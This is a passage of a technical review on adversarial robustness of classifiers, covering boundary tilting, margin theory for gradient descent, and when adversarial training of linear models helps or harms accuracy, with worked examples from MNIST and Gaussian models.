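The model classifies all 200 points correctly from the first step. After that, the margin rises towards its maximum of 0.1, as the theorem predicts. Increasing the margin by this tenth of a unit moves the boundary almost 5 units closer to all the points that don't set the margin.

The tilt also makes it possible for a point to cross the learned boundary without crossing the true one. After 1,000 steps, an ordinary point has to move by 5 to cross the learned boundary, which also brings it to the true boundary. After a million steps, a perturbation of length 0.67 is enough to flip the prediction, but it moves the point mostly parallel to the true boundary. The point's first coordinate falls only from 5 to 4.91, so its true class doesn't change. A perturbation in this direction would need a length of 37 to change the true class. With an ε of 1, the longer training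 therefore allows perturbations to flip the predicted labels of ordinary points but not their true labels, so adversarial training would be right to keep the original labels of these perturbed points.

Tanay and Griffin call this mechanism boundary tilting, and they produced it with the images whose right half is black in one class and white in the other. They replaced 5% of the images with pure noise, so any classifier must have an error of at least 2.5% on new images. A support vector machine with a suitable penalty on its weights ignored most of the noise images, and its weights were 3° from the difference between the class averages. Without the penalty, the machine classified every training image correctly, including the noise, and its weights were 87° from that difference. This largest-margin boundary made the smallest separation between the classes as large as possible, but the average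 separation was very small, and barely visible perturbations changed the predictions.

They then trained support vector machines on the MNIST 3s and 7s with seven penalty strengths. The angle between the weights and the average 3 minus the average 7 was about 4° with the strongest penalty and 83° with the weakest. Training error approached zero at the three weakest penalties, but test error was lowest at an intermediate one. Turning the weights partly away from the difference between the class averages therefore improved the classifier, because pixels differ in how much they vary and how useful they are. Beyond that point, the weights turned towards directions in which the images vary little, which only helped the model fit individual training images.

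A boundary can tilt sharply even when test accuracy is high. When Tanay and Griffin rescaled the pixels so that each varied by the same amount, the support vector machine had a test error of only 1.2%, but its weights were about 86° from the difference between the class averages. A few pixels near the edge of the image dominated the weights because the rescaling had magnified their tiny variations. An attacker could flip the predicted label by altering pixels outside the digit, leaving the 3 or 7 itself unchanged.

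### How the bias can tilt the boundary

In the MNIST experiments, the weights never tilted along directions in which the images did not vary at all, because tilting there does not improve the fit. Gradient descent can still produce such a tilt if the model has a bias b. The usual way to add a bias is to give every input an extra coordinate that always equals 1 and treat b as its weight. Gradient descent then approaches the solution with the smallest ‖w‖₂² + b², whereas the largest margin requires the smallest ‖w‖₂² regardless of b.

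Suppose there are two training points, (11, 1) in class +1 and (9, 1) in class −1. The boundary farthest from both is the vertical line x = 10, at distance 1 from each. The weights (1, 0) and a bias of −10 produce this boundary, with scores of 1 and −1. Gradient descent instead approaches the weights (1, −5) and a bias of −5, which give the same scores with a smaller sum of squares. Because the second coordinate is always 1, the weight on it acts as a second bias. But this weight also tilts the boundary by 79°, which reduces its distance from the two points from 1 to 0.2. Subtracting the average point, (10, 1), from both inputs before training would remove the problem in this example.

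Nar, Ocal and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Entropy Loss and Low-Rank Features Have Responsibility for Adversarial Examples*, proved a general version. Cross-entropy is the logistic loss extended to any number of classes. If the data are separable and take a constant value Δₖ along each of several perpendicular directions, the margin that gradient descent approaches is at most

1 / √(1/γ² + B² ΣΔₖ²)

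where γ is the largest possible margin. B is the limiting bias, with the weights scaled so that the closest scores from opposite classes differ by 2. In the example, γ is 1, B is −5 and the only Δ is 1, which gives 1/√26, or 0.2. The more directions there are in which the data do not vary, the more terms the sum has and the smaller the margin can become.

They argued that neural networks are often in this situation. The last layer of a network is a linear classifier whose inputs, called features, are the outputs of the layer before it. In a network they trained on two CIFAR-10 classes using gradient descent with momentum, the features of all the training images lay in a two-dimensional subspace. With two other training methods, 20 of the 84 dimensions contained almost all the variation in the features. A small change to the features might be enough to flip the prediction.

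As a remedy, they proposed training on the differences between pairs of examples from opposite classes, which cancels any value that all the data share. For linear classifiers, they proved that this leads to the largest-margin direction. On photographs of planes and horses, a network trained on such pairs had a test accuracy of 94.65%, compared with 93.65% for one trained with cross-entropy, and was much harder to attack.

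However, the experiment does not isolate the cause. A large distance in the last layer does not imply a large distance in pixels, and the pairwise logistic loss failed to give neural networks a large margin in the input space. Nar and colleagues therefore switched to a squared loss on the pairs. They suggested that this loss also keeps the features from changing too quickly with the input, which would increase the distances whether or not the features fill their space.

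### Distances measured during the training of neural networks

Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, followed the distances from epoch to epoch. They could not calculate them exactly for a neural network, so they used DeepFool, the minimal attack described earlier. For a network with several classes, it works as follows:

1. Replace each class's output with its linear approximation at the current point. The boundary between the predicted class c and another class k is then a hyperplane at distance |f_k − f_c| / ‖∇f_k − ∇f_c‖₂, where ∇f is the gradient of an output with respect to the input.
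2. Find the class whose hyperplane is nearest, and move the point onto that hyperplane.
3. If the network still predicts the original class, repeat from the new point. Otherwise stop, and take the length of the total movement as the estimated distance.

They trained a convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and a fully connected network on MNIST. In every epoch, they averaged the estimates over a random sample of images, using 1,000 training images and 1,000 test images for Fashion-MNIST. The abstract also lists CIFAR-10, but according to an appendix, those results will come in a future version.

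Before training, the images were very close to the boundary. The average distance jumped to its peak after the first epoch and then declined. On Fashion-MNIST, the decline was steep at first and continued through the 40 epochs shown, while on MNIST it was small. The pattern held for both training and test images, in both the Euclidean and maximum norms.

The initial jump matches the Gaussian example, where better alignment increases the distances. Tilting could explain the decline, but Mickisch and colleagues did not measure it and wrote that they could not offer "a clear and provable explanation". They rejected overfitting as the cause because the test error was still falling while the distances shrank. The falling test error is weak evidence against tilting, since tilting along a low-variance direction hardly changes the test predictions. The researchers also doubted that the networks were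 too small to be both accurate and robust, because the same architectures kept larger distances under adversarial training.

In the comparison runs, adversarial images replaced half of every training batch. The average distance again jumped after the first epoch, but on Fashion-MNIST the decline that followed was slight and began later than with standard training. On MNIST, the distance rose slightly during training and was nearly twice as large as with standard training. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes tilting along low-variance directions. This could explain the results, but they do not test the conjecture directly.

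Average distances can also change when the model misclassifies different images. Mickisch and colleagues counted every distance as positive, even for misclassified images, which were much closer to the boundary than the others. When the boundary moves past a misclassified image, that image joins the correctly classified ones with a distance near zero and lowers their average. The researchers found that this explained only part of the decline, because correctly classified images in general were moving closer to the boundary.

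### How accurate the estimates are

DeepFool gives only an upper bound on the distance. It finds a point with a different predicted class, so the boundary is at least that close, but another part of it may be closer. In principle, the estimates could therefore fall because DeepFool finds smaller perturbations in later epochs, even if the true distances stay the same.

A lower bound on the distance to the boundary would settle the question. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes the standard bound. If the predicted class's score exceeds the next highest by q, and this gap can change by at most L per unit the input moves, then the boundary is at least q/L away. For a linear classifier, q/L is exactly the distance, but for deep networks the L that can be guaranteed is often so large that q/L is too small to be useful.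 Mickisch and colleagues left lower bounds to future work.

Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume*, found that when training continues long past the lowest test loss, the gradient of the loss becomes vanishingly small at many points far from the boundary. Attacks that rely on this gradient then often fail to find the boundary. If DeepFool has a similar problem, it should overestimate distances late in training, which would not explain why the measured distances fell.

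More recent measurements seem to focus on finished networks. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched for the boundary around 100 CIFAR-10 test images in many perpendicular directions. Adversarial training increased the distances to the boundary, and the training method affected them much more than the architecture or test accuracy. With standard training, they found more than 50 perpendicular directions in which a perturbation too small to notice crossed the boundary, flipping the predicted label without changing the true class. This is consistent with a non-linear form of tilting, but measurements taken after training cannot show whether the boundary moved closer to the images during training.

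### How much distances vary between images

An average distance can be a poor guide to individual images. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, trained a 12-layer network to tell ships from planes in CIFAR-10. They represented each image by 200 numbers that summarise its main patterns, instead of by its pixels. For each image, they searched directly for the closest point where the network's two outputs were equal. This search can miss the closest point, but several algorithms almost always agreed on the answer.

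They also tested two shortcuts that use the gradient. The first calculated the distance from a single linear approximation, without checking where the boundary was, and gave values that were too small, sometimes by a factor of 20 or more. The second followed the gradient's direction until the prediction changed. Its distances were only 6% too large on average, although for 7% of the images the path left the range of valid images before it reached the boundary. DeepFool also continues until the prediction changes, so its bound may be fairly tight, at least on networks like this one.

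The distances varied widely across the training set. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary describe one image that was 0.178 from the boundary and another that was 2.14 from it. They compared these distances with a perturbation size of 0.5, which other researchers had used. An attack that maximised the loss within this limit moved the closer image by 0.494, nearly three times the distance needed to reach the boundary. No perturbation of size 0.5 could change the prediction for the other image.

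## What large perturbations do to adversarial training of a linear classifier

Adversarial training applies the same perturbation size to every example, regardless of its distance from the boundary. For a linear classifier, we can calculate how this affects the loss, then use the loss to find which boundary training produces.

### Shifting the data and rescaling the loss

Write s for an example's signed distance to the boundary, so that y f(x) = ‖w‖₂s. The worst Euclidean perturbation lowers s by ε, and the logistic loss becomes

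log(1 + exp(−‖w‖₂(s − ε)))

Galloway and colleagues used this formula to compare adversarial training with weight decay. Adversarial training shifts all the data by ε towards the wrong side of the decision boundary. Weight decay adds a penalty such as λ‖w‖₂ to the loss. This keeps the weight vector short, which rescales the loss without moving the data. The table shows the loss of five examples under each change.

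| Signed distance s | Weight length 4, no attack | Weight length 4, ε = 1.5 | Weight length 1, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 4.02 | 10.00 | 1.31 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 6.00 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 2.13 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.0003 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.00001 | 0.002 | 0.05 |

With shorter weights, correctly classified examples still have a loss below 0.69 and misclassified ones a loss above it. Under the attack, an example's loss is below 0.69 only if the example is on the correct side of the boundary and more than 1.5 away from it. The example at distance 1 is on the correct side, but its loss of 2.13 is higher than the loss of a misclassified example in the last column. Longer weights would increase its loss.

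*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) proves that the formula extends to any norm used to measure the perturbation, with the attack subtracting ε times the dual norm of the weights from y f(x). The dual norm is the largest value of w·δ over perturbations δ of size 1, which gives the ‖w‖₂ and ‖w‖₁ from earlier.

The adversarial loss is convex in the weights and bias for any norm. *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Charles, Wright and colleagues, 2019) showed this for the Euclidean case. Because the loss is convex for every ε, every local minimum is a global minimum, and we can study the effect of large perturbations by asking which weights minimise the loss.

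### Perturbations smaller than the margin

Suppose the training data are separable, and let γ be the largest margin that any hyperplane achieves. If ε is smaller than γ, the largest-margin boundary keeps every training example on the correct side even under attack. With weights of length R normal to that boundary, each example's adversarial loss is at most log(1 + exp(−R(γ − ε))). This bound tends to zero as R grows, so no finite weights minimize the loss, just as in ordinary training.

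A Euclidean attack also leaves the limiting direction unchanged. It reduces the distance from every example to every hyperplane by ε, so the hyperplane with the largest minimum distance stays the same. Li, Fang and colleagues (2019) proved in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* that gradient descent converges to this direction. Their proof covers a model without a bias, trained with the exponential loss, e^(−y f(x)), but they expect it to extend to the logistic loss.

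They also proved that adversarial training can converge to the largest-margin direction much faster, with an error that shrinks roughly as 1/√T over T steps instead of 1/log T. This rate requires an ε closer to γ the more steps one plans to take, so the trainer needs to know γ in advance. For a fixed ε, their bounds still give a rate of 1/log T but with a better constant, because the length of the weights eventually grows like log T/(γ − ε) while the part pointing away from the largest-margin direction stays bounded. Setting ε to 90% of γ therefore makes the bound on the remaining error about ten times smaller.

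Charles and colleagues worked directly with the logistic loss and proved the weaker result that adversarial training reaches a margin of at least ε in a number of steps polynomial in 1/(γ − ε). Once the average loss over n examples falls below log(2)/n, no single example can have a loss above log 2, so every example has s ≥ ε. Ordinary gradient descent can need exponentially many steps to reach the same margin, although their example uses a single training point and badly chosen starting weights.

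Their experiments used ε = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 on two species from the Iris dataset of flower measurements, where γ is about 1.22. Each time, the margin rose quickly to ε and then grew slowly.

Adversarial training can still produce a poor boundary. In the earlier example with 198 ordinary points and two exceptional ones, the largest-margin boundary is tilted by 89° from the true one. Adversarial training with an ε below the margin of 0.1 converges toward the same boundary, and may reach it sooner.

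### Perturbations larger than the margin

Once ε exceeds γ, every hyperplane has at least one training example whose signed distance is at most γ, so a perturbation of size ε can put that example on the wrong side by at least ε − γ. With weights of length R, its loss is at least R(ε − γ), so the average loss over n examples is at least R(ε − γ)/n. Zero weights have a loss of log 2, so the best weights can't be longer than n log(2)/(ε − γ). Li and colleagues proved that there is exactly one best set of weights when ε exceeds γ, again for the exponential loss.

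They also proved that these weights are the ones that ordinary training would find with a suitable amount of weight decay. The reason is that the exponential loss turns the attack into a common factor:

e^(−y f(x) + ε‖w‖) = e^(ε‖w‖) · e^(−y f(x))

Under the exponential loss, the attack multiplies every example's loss by the same factor, so it doesn't change the examples' relative influence. Taking the logarithm of the average loss turns this factor into an added penalty, ε‖w‖, which is weight decay. Training on the shifted data is therefore equivalent to training on the original data with this penalty.

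The logistic loss rises roughly linearly on the wrong side of the boundary, which caps the influence of any one example, so a large perturbation evens out the influence of examples at different distances. With weights of length 4 and no attack, a correctly classified example at distance 1 from the boundary has about 54 times as much influence on the updates as one at distance 2. The ratio falls to 7 with ε = 1.5, and with ε = 3 the two count almost equally. When all examples count equally, training turns the weights towards the difference between the class averages. Weight decay has a similar effect because it shrinks the weights. With weights of length 1 and no attack, the ratio is 2.3.

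This can improve a boundary. The table gives the best weights in the 200-point example for different Euclidean perturbation sizes, calculated by setting the slope of the loss to zero.

| ε | Length of the best weights | Tilt from the true boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | no finite best | 89° |
| 0.2 | 2.0 | 29° |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 10° |
| 1 | 1.6 | 5° |
| 4 | 3.2 | 0.3° |
| 5 | 0 | no boundary |

An ε of 0.5 is five times the margin. It pushes both exceptional points, which lie on the true boundary, over to the wrong side while training keeps their old labels. Yet the learned boundary is far better than with ε = 0.05, because the model can no longer fit those two points and fits only the other 198. The ordinary points stay in their true class even at ε = 4. Exceeding the margin therefore does not by itself harm the boundary. In this example, learning ends with the jump to the last row.

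### When the best weights are zero

With zero weights, a model gives every input the same probability. The best it can do is to match p, the share of training examples in class +1. To see whether any other weights do better, lengthen them slightly from zero in the direction v, a vector of length 1. Per unit of length, the loss of an example in class +1 changes by −(1 − p)(v·x − ε), and the loss of one in class −1 by p(v·x + ε). Averaging over the training set gives a slope of

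p(1 − p)[2ε − v·(μ₊ − μ₋)]

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the class averages. Small changes to the bias add nothing to the slope, because the bias is already at its best value.

The 2ε term comes from the attack, which raises the loss as the weights grow, and the other term is the reduction in loss from telling the classes apart. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this second term is at most ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖₂. If ε is at least half the distance between the class averages, the slope at zero weights is therefore not negative in any direction. Because the loss is convex, it can't fall below its value at zero farther away either, so zero weights minimize the loss. If ε is smaller, moving the weights from zero towards μ₊ − μ₋ lowers the loss.

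At the threshold, the attacker can move both class averages to the point midway between them. This is why the earlier Gaussian example, with class means at distance 2 from the boundary, reached zero weights at ε = 2. In the 200-point example, the threshold is 4.95. The margin can't exceed the threshold, because the smallest distance in a dataset can't be larger than the average.

The threshold depends on little besides the class averages. Ribeiro and colleagues had derived it for regression with a squared loss, where zero weights are best exactly when ε ≥ ‖Xᵀy‖/‖y‖₁. The rows of X are the inputs and y is the list of outputs. For two equally common classes labelled +1 and −1, this is again half the distance between the class averages.

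Adding a squared weight penalty, λ‖w‖₂², doesn't change the value of ε above which the best weights are zero, because the penalty's slope at zero is zero. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) adds this penalty to a worst-case loss. The penalty can shrink the weights, but it can't make them nonzero once ε is past that threshold. Galloway and colleagues likewise found that beyond a certain point, even strong weight decay could not restore learning.

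They regarded weight decay as the safer method because it stays stable at any strength. This is true of the squared penalty, which shrinks the weights without making them exactly zero. But their theoretical analysis uses the unsquared penalty λ‖w‖₂, which also has a threshold. For equally common classes, the best weights are zero once λ reaches a quarter of the distance between the class averages.

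### The maximum-norm version

For a maximum-norm attack, the penalty term in the slope becomes 2ε‖v‖₁, and the gain v·(μ₊ − μ₋) is at most ‖v‖₁ times the largest difference between the class averages in any coordinate. Zero weights are therefore best exactly when ε is at least half that difference.

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026), a theoretical study of a simplified kind of neural network, uses a stricter condition. It assumes that ε√d is smaller than the Euclidean length of a mean vector μ, so that the attacker cannot completely cancel the signal in the mean. If the class averages are μ and −μ, a linear classifier can keep non-zero weights beyond this limit, until ε reaches the largest entry of μ. The two conditions coincide only when all the entries have the same size.

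The approach to the threshold also differs between the norms. For a maximum-norm attack, setting the slope to zero at the best weights shows that a coordinate can have a non-zero weight only if the class averages differ by exactly 2ε there. Each example counts in these averages in proportion to the probability that the attacked model gives to the wrong class. Coordinates with a smaller difference get zero weight. Ribeiro and colleagues found the same sparsity in linear regression. On a dataset of diabetes patients, maximum-norm adversarial training gave almost the same weights as the Lasso, a standard method that penalises ‖w‖₁ to select a few useful variables.

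This can harm a boundary that was perfect to begin with. Take two equally common Gaussian classes with variance 1 in each of two coordinates and means at (2, 1) and (−2, −1). The best classifier has weights in the direction (2, 1) and a clean error of 1.3%. A maximum-norm attack of size ε takes ε off each coordinate of the mean, so training with unlimited data gives these results:

| ε | Direction of the best weights | Clean error |
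|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1) | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | (3, 1) | 1.3% |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2.3% |
| 2 | zero weights | 50% |

At ε = 0.5 the error rises only in the second decimal place. At ε = 1 the model gives the second coordinate no weight, although that coordinate carries useful information. By contrast, training against the Euclidean attack on the earlier Gaussian classes shortened the weight vector without changing its direction.

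### The experiment on handwritten 3s and 7s

Galloway and colleagues compared the methods on the same task as Goodfellow and colleagues, using logistic regression to distinguish MNIST 3s from 7s. The robust errors below are for fast gradient sign perturbations of size 0.25.

| Model | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (Goodfellow and colleagues) | 1.6% | 99% |
| Average 3 minus average 7, no training | 5.2% | about 60% |
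| The same weights, then training with ‖w‖₂ decay | 4% | 59% |
| Random start, ‖w‖₂ decay, λ = 3.25 | about 4% | 64% |
| Random start, ‖w‖₁ decay, λ = 3.25 | about 4% | 43% |
| ‖w‖₁ decay, λ = 32 | not reported | 25% |
| Adversarial training, ε = 0.25 | about 4% | about 29% |
| Adversarial training, ε = 0.5 | failed to train | failed to train |

Adversarial training did much better than ‖w‖₂ decay on the attack it was trained for, at about the same clean error. It also beat the milder ‖w‖₁ decay. Only the very strong ‖w‖₁ decay had a lower robust error, but without its clean error we can't tell how much clean accuracy it lost. The values of λ are not on the same scale as ε. If the penalty were λ‖w‖₁ added to the average loss, any λ above 0.25 would give zero weights for pixels between 0 and 1, so the code must have scaled the penalty down.

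Galloway and colleagues argued that a single score at one perturbation size favors models that fit one kind of attack, so the low robust error did not make adversarial training the better method. They tried a different attack, setting a small number of pixels to full brightness where the adversarially trained model had its largest and smallest weights. With about 20 pixels changed, that model did no better than guessing. The ordinary model withstood this attack but not the fast gradient sign attack, and the model with ‖w‖₂ decay was reasonably robust to both.

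The comparison is somewhat unfair because the pixel positions came from the adversarially trained model and a similar one with strong ‖w‖₁ decay. An attack based on the other models' weights might have hurt those models more. Still, the coordinate rule explains why adversarial training would produce this weakness. At ε = 0.25, a pixel keeps a nonzero weight only if its weighted class averages differ by at least 0.5. Few pixels differ that much between 3s and 7s, so the decision depends entirely on those few. A maximum-norm attacker can change each of them by only 0.25, but an attacker who can turn a few pixels from black to white benefits greatly from such concentrated weights.

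Training with ‖w‖₁ decay concentrates the weights for much the same reason. When nearly all the attacked examples are on the wrong side of the decision boundary, the logistic loss is nearly linear, and adversarial training amounts to adding ε‖w‖₁ to the loss. Galloway and colleagues observed this too, and the two methods produce similar-looking weights in their pictures.

### Why training fails at 0.5

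The zero-weight condition predicts the failure at ε = 0.5 from the pixel range alone. If every pixel lies between 0 and 1, so do the class averages, which can therefore differ by at most 1 at any pixel. Half of the largest difference is then at most 0.5, so the best weights at ε = 0.5 are zero for 3s against 7s and for any other pair of classes with pixels in this range.

Galloway and colleagues attributed the failure to the overlap of the class averages, which agrees with this calculation. They also said that the model lacked the capacity to fit the remaining noise, but no model, however large, could have succeeded. A perturbation of 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey one in which every pixel is 0.5. Any classifier has to give this grey image a single label, which is wrong for every image of the other class. If the classes are equally common, the robust error is therefore at least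 50% for every classifier, linear or not.

Their picture of the weights at ε = 0.5 shows noise where the calculation predicts zeros, most likely because of the optimiser. The penalty ε‖w‖₁ has a kink at zero, so its slope doesn't shrink as a weight approaches zero, and fixed-size steps tend to jump back and forth across it. In *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024) found that gradient descent on fast gradient sign examples converges slowly for linear models, which makes the solutions inaccurate. They made the loss smooth by replacing the norm with an extra variable t, which the algorithm keeps at least as large as the norm requires. For maximum-norm attacks, the step that enforces this constraint sets small weights to exactly zero. After k steps, the guaranteed error is proportional to 1/k, or to 1/k² with an accelerated version,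 compared with 1/√k for the usual method.

The same paper also uses the zero-weight threshold to choose a default ε. If the labels are random, the best weights ought to be zero, so the default is just large enough to make them zero. A real relationship between inputs and labels can still produce nonzero weights at this ε. When predicting a trait of 504 lines of wheat from their genomes, maximum-norm adversarial training with this default explained 35% of the variation, compared with 38% for a Lasso whose penalty was tuned on the data. This is a regression problem with much smaller perturbations than in the MNIST experiment, but the result suggests that the trouble on MNIST came from the size of ε and not from adversarial training of linear models as such.

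Goodfellow and colleagues thought the attack was fair at ε = 0.25 because MNIST pixels are nearly all close to 0 or 1, so a classifier could in principle recover the original image by rounding each pixel. A linear classifier cannot round, so it loses accuracy under an attack that a non-linear one might undo. Goodfellow and colleagues also wrote that people can read such images without difficulty, but Galloway and colleagues found their own perturbed images ambiguous.

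### When the penalty fades

Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that in adversarial training, the penalty from the attack can disappear once a model is confident, whereas the penalty from ‖w‖₁ decay never does. They added that this disappearance "is not guaranteed to happen" and that adversarial training worsens underfitting in a model that already underfits. Galloway and colleagues replied that the penalty fades only for confident correct predictions, which are possible only when ε is small, and reported that it did not fade in their experiment.

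As shown earlier, making the classifier more confident does not remove the penalty on examples within ε of the boundary. With a Euclidean ε of 1.5, as the length of the weight vector grows from 1 to 4, the loss added by the attack rises from 0.66 to 2.11 for an example at distance 1 and falls from 0.15 to 0.002 for an example at distance 3.

The penalty fades on the whole training set only if every example ends up on the correct side of the boundary and more than ε from it. This happens when the data are separable and ε is below the largest margin. When ε is above that margin, the best weights are finite and part of the penalty always remains. At ε = 0.25, the adversarially trained model still misclassified about 29% of the attacked 3s and 7s, so the penalty was active on images like those. Goodfellow and colleagues' suggestion is correct for small perturbations, and their caveat covers the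 case that Galloway and colleagues tested.

Even a penalty that fades can leave a permanent mark on the boundary. Li and colleagues proved that with a maximum-norm attack below the margin, the weights approach the direction that maximises the smallest value of

(y w·x − ε‖w‖₁)/‖w‖₂

over the training set. Take a single training point in each class, (3, 1) and (−3, −1). Ordinary training ends with weights in the direction (3, 1), and adversarial training with ε = 0.5 ends with the direction (2.5, 0.5), although by then the attack adds almost nothing to the loss. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) defines the same direction for logistic regression. It is the largest-margin direction for a dataset that contains every allowed perturbation of every example, each with its original label.

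### Whether the model learns to be wrong

Galloway and colleagues went further, arguing that if ε‖w‖₁ outweighs the score, the model "may intentionally learn to make wrong predictions" because this gives it larger updates for shrinking the weights. Weight decay would not carry this risk, since its penalty does not depend on the labels.

Large perturbations can make the trained model misclassify individual examples or reduce its weights to zero, but they cannot make it wrong on average. Gradient descent lowers the loss and has no tendency toward large updates. Because the logistic loss is convex, the average loss is at least the loss at the average value of y f(x) − ε‖w‖. If that average is negative, the loss is above log 2, which is the loss at zero weights. So at the best weights, the average of y f(x) must be at least ε‖w‖, which means that the average signed distance on clean data is at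 least ε unless the weights are zero.

An error in the original formula may have contributed to the claim. Galloway and colleagues pointed out that Goodfellow and colleagues had left a label out of the perturbation, so the "attack" lowered the loss for one of the classes. With the label restored, the penalty is the same for both classes. A large training step could still carry the model's weights past zero and make its predictions wrong for a time, but the step size would be the cause.

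They also described a feedback loop in which the weights shrink while the training loss steadily rises. Gradient descent with small enough steps cannot raise the loss it minimises, so if the adversarial loss rose, the steps were too large. But the loss on clean images can rise even when training works as intended, because smaller weights make the model less confident.

### Whether better models have more to lose

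Convexity is also relevant to the claim that adversarial training becomes more destructive as a model gets closer to a good solution. When there is one best set of weights, training leads to it from any starting point. In Galloway and colleagues' experiments at ε = 0.25, the model always ended with the same weights, whether it began at random or at the average 3 minus the average 7, and with or without a little weight decay. Choosing the attack direction from the model's prediction instead of the true label made no difference.

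How much harm this does depends on where the model starts. In the two-coordinate Gaussian example with ε = 1, attacks on a model with a perfect boundary push 19% of the attacked inputs across it into the other true class, and training then raises the clean error from 1.3% to 2.3%. A model that starts with all its weight on the weaker second coordinate has a clean error of 16%, which the same training lowers to 2.3%. So the claim is right for this example, in the sense that training harms only models whose clean error starts below 2.3%.

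The accuracy figures for the 3s and 7s don't show such a loss. The model with ‖w‖₂ decay, which started from the difference between the class averages, had a clean error of 4%. Adversarial training from the same start also gave a clean error of about 4%, with half the robust error of the weight-decay model. The evidence of damage at ε = 0.25 comes from the attack on about 20 pixels and from the weights, in which Galloway and colleagues could no longer recognise a 3 or a 7.

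## How sample size affects adversarially trained linear classifiers

In the Gaussian examples so far, which assumed unlimited data, adversarial training did harm only when the perturbations were large compared with the distance between the classes. With few training examples, it can harm a linear classifier even if no perturbation changes an input's true class. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022) proved this for a simple model in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*. They showed that adversarial training can increase even the robust error, which it is meant to reduce.

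### Harm without true-label flips

In the model, only the first coordinate of an input depends on the class. It equals r/2 in class +1 and −r/2 in class −1. The other d − 1 coordinates are Gaussian noise, here with variance 1. The true boundary is the hyperplane where the first coordinate is zero, and a classifier with all its weight on that coordinate makes no mistakes. The training set has n examples, fewer than d − 1.

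The attacker may change only the first coordinate, and by less than r/2. No perturbation reaches the true boundary, so adversarial training is always right to keep the original label. Clarysse and colleagues call such attacks, which concentrate on the class information, "directed attacks". The perturbation size used in training, ε_tr, may differ from the size used in testing, ε_te.

With so few examples, the training set is linearly separable in the noise coordinates alone, purely by chance. Let γ be the largest margin that the noise alone allows. Now give the classifier a weight a on the signal and a weight c on the best noise direction, with a² + c² = 1. The signal adds a·r/2 to the signed distance of every example, and the noise adds at least cγ, so the margin is

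a·r/2 + cγ

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the margin is largest when a and c are in the ratio r/2 to γ. The attack lowers the signal's contribution from r/2 to r/2 − ε_tr and leaves the noise alone. The largest-margin solution under attack therefore has

a : c = (r/2 − ε_tr) : γ

A larger ε_tr moves weight from the signal to the noise, which separates the training examples but is useless for new ones. On a new input, the noise contributes a random amount with mean zero, and the robust error is

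Φ(−(r/2 − ε_tr)(r/2 − ε_te)/γ)

Setting the test attack size ε_te to zero gives the clean error. The clean and robust errors both rise with the training attack size ε_tr, as long as ε_tr and ε_te are below r/2.

Clarysse and colleagues proved that γ lies within 1 + √(2 log(2/δ)/n) of √((d − 1)/n) with probability at least 1 − δ. For their simulations with d = 1000, r = 12 and n = 50, a typical value of γ is 4.36. The table uses this value and a test attack of size 4.

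| ε_tr | Tilt | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36° | under 0.01% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 47° | under 0.01% | 3% |
| 4 | 65° | 0.3% | 18% |
| 5 | 77° | 8% | 32% |

Matching the training attack to the test attack, the usual advice, raises the robust error from 0.3% to 18%. Given the bounds on γ, the increase is between 10 and 23 percentage points with 95% probability. Clarysse and colleagues drew five datasets of this size and trained logistic regressions on them with ε_tr from 1 to 5. They trained for up to ten million epochs because convergence is slow. The gap in robust error between adversarial and ordinary training grew with ε_tr, as the theorem predicts.

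### Clean error and susceptibility

An attacked input counts as an error if the model already misclassifies it or if the attacker can change the prediction. Clarysse and colleagues define susceptibility as the share of inputs whose prediction the attacker can change. The robust error is at most the sum of the clean error and the susceptibility.

Adversarial training can lower susceptibility unhelpfully, by making a classifier rely less on the signal. A classifier that ignores the signal entirely is immune to attacks on it but wrong half the time. With r halved to 6 and a test attack of size 2.5, raising ε_tr from 0 to 2.5 increases the clean error from 2% to 37%. Susceptibility rises from 37% to 40%, then falls to 21%. This fall is too small to offset the added clean error, so the robust error rises from 37% to 48%.

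Clarysse and colleagues describe falling susceptibility as the dominant pattern when data are scarce. But for r = 12, their formula shows susceptibility rising from 0.3% to 31% as ε_tr goes from 0 to 5. In that case, adversarial training makes the predictions both less accurate and easier to change.

### Why the direction of the attack matters

The harm in this model occurs because the attack weakens the signal but not the noise. As shown earlier, a Euclidean attack smaller than the margin does not change the largest-margin direction. The margin here is √(6² + 4.36²), or about 7.4, so Euclidean adversarial training with ε = 4 would produce the same boundary as ordinary training.

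Training against a maximum-norm attack would even help the classifier find the true boundary, because the attack can shift all 999 noise coordinates at once and so penalizes relying on them. When each noise coordinate is multiplied by the label and averaged over the 50 examples, the result rarely exceeds 0.6 in absolute value. With a maximum-norm ε of 0.6, using the noise therefore raises the training loss more than it lowers it, and training usually ends at the true boundary.

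Clarysse and colleagues extended their theorem to attacks with a limit on the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates. The most effective attack of this kind puts the entire allowed change into the coordinate with the largest weight. This is normally the signal coordinate, because the noise weight is spread over hundreds of coordinates.

More data removes the harm by making the noise less useful. The next table gives the formula's results for d = 10,000, r = 12, ε_tr = 4.5 and ε_te = 4.

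| Training examples | Robust error, ordinary training | Robust error, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20% | 42% |
| 200 | 4% | 33% |
| 1,000 | under 0.01% | 16% |
| 5,000 | under 0.01% | 0.2% |

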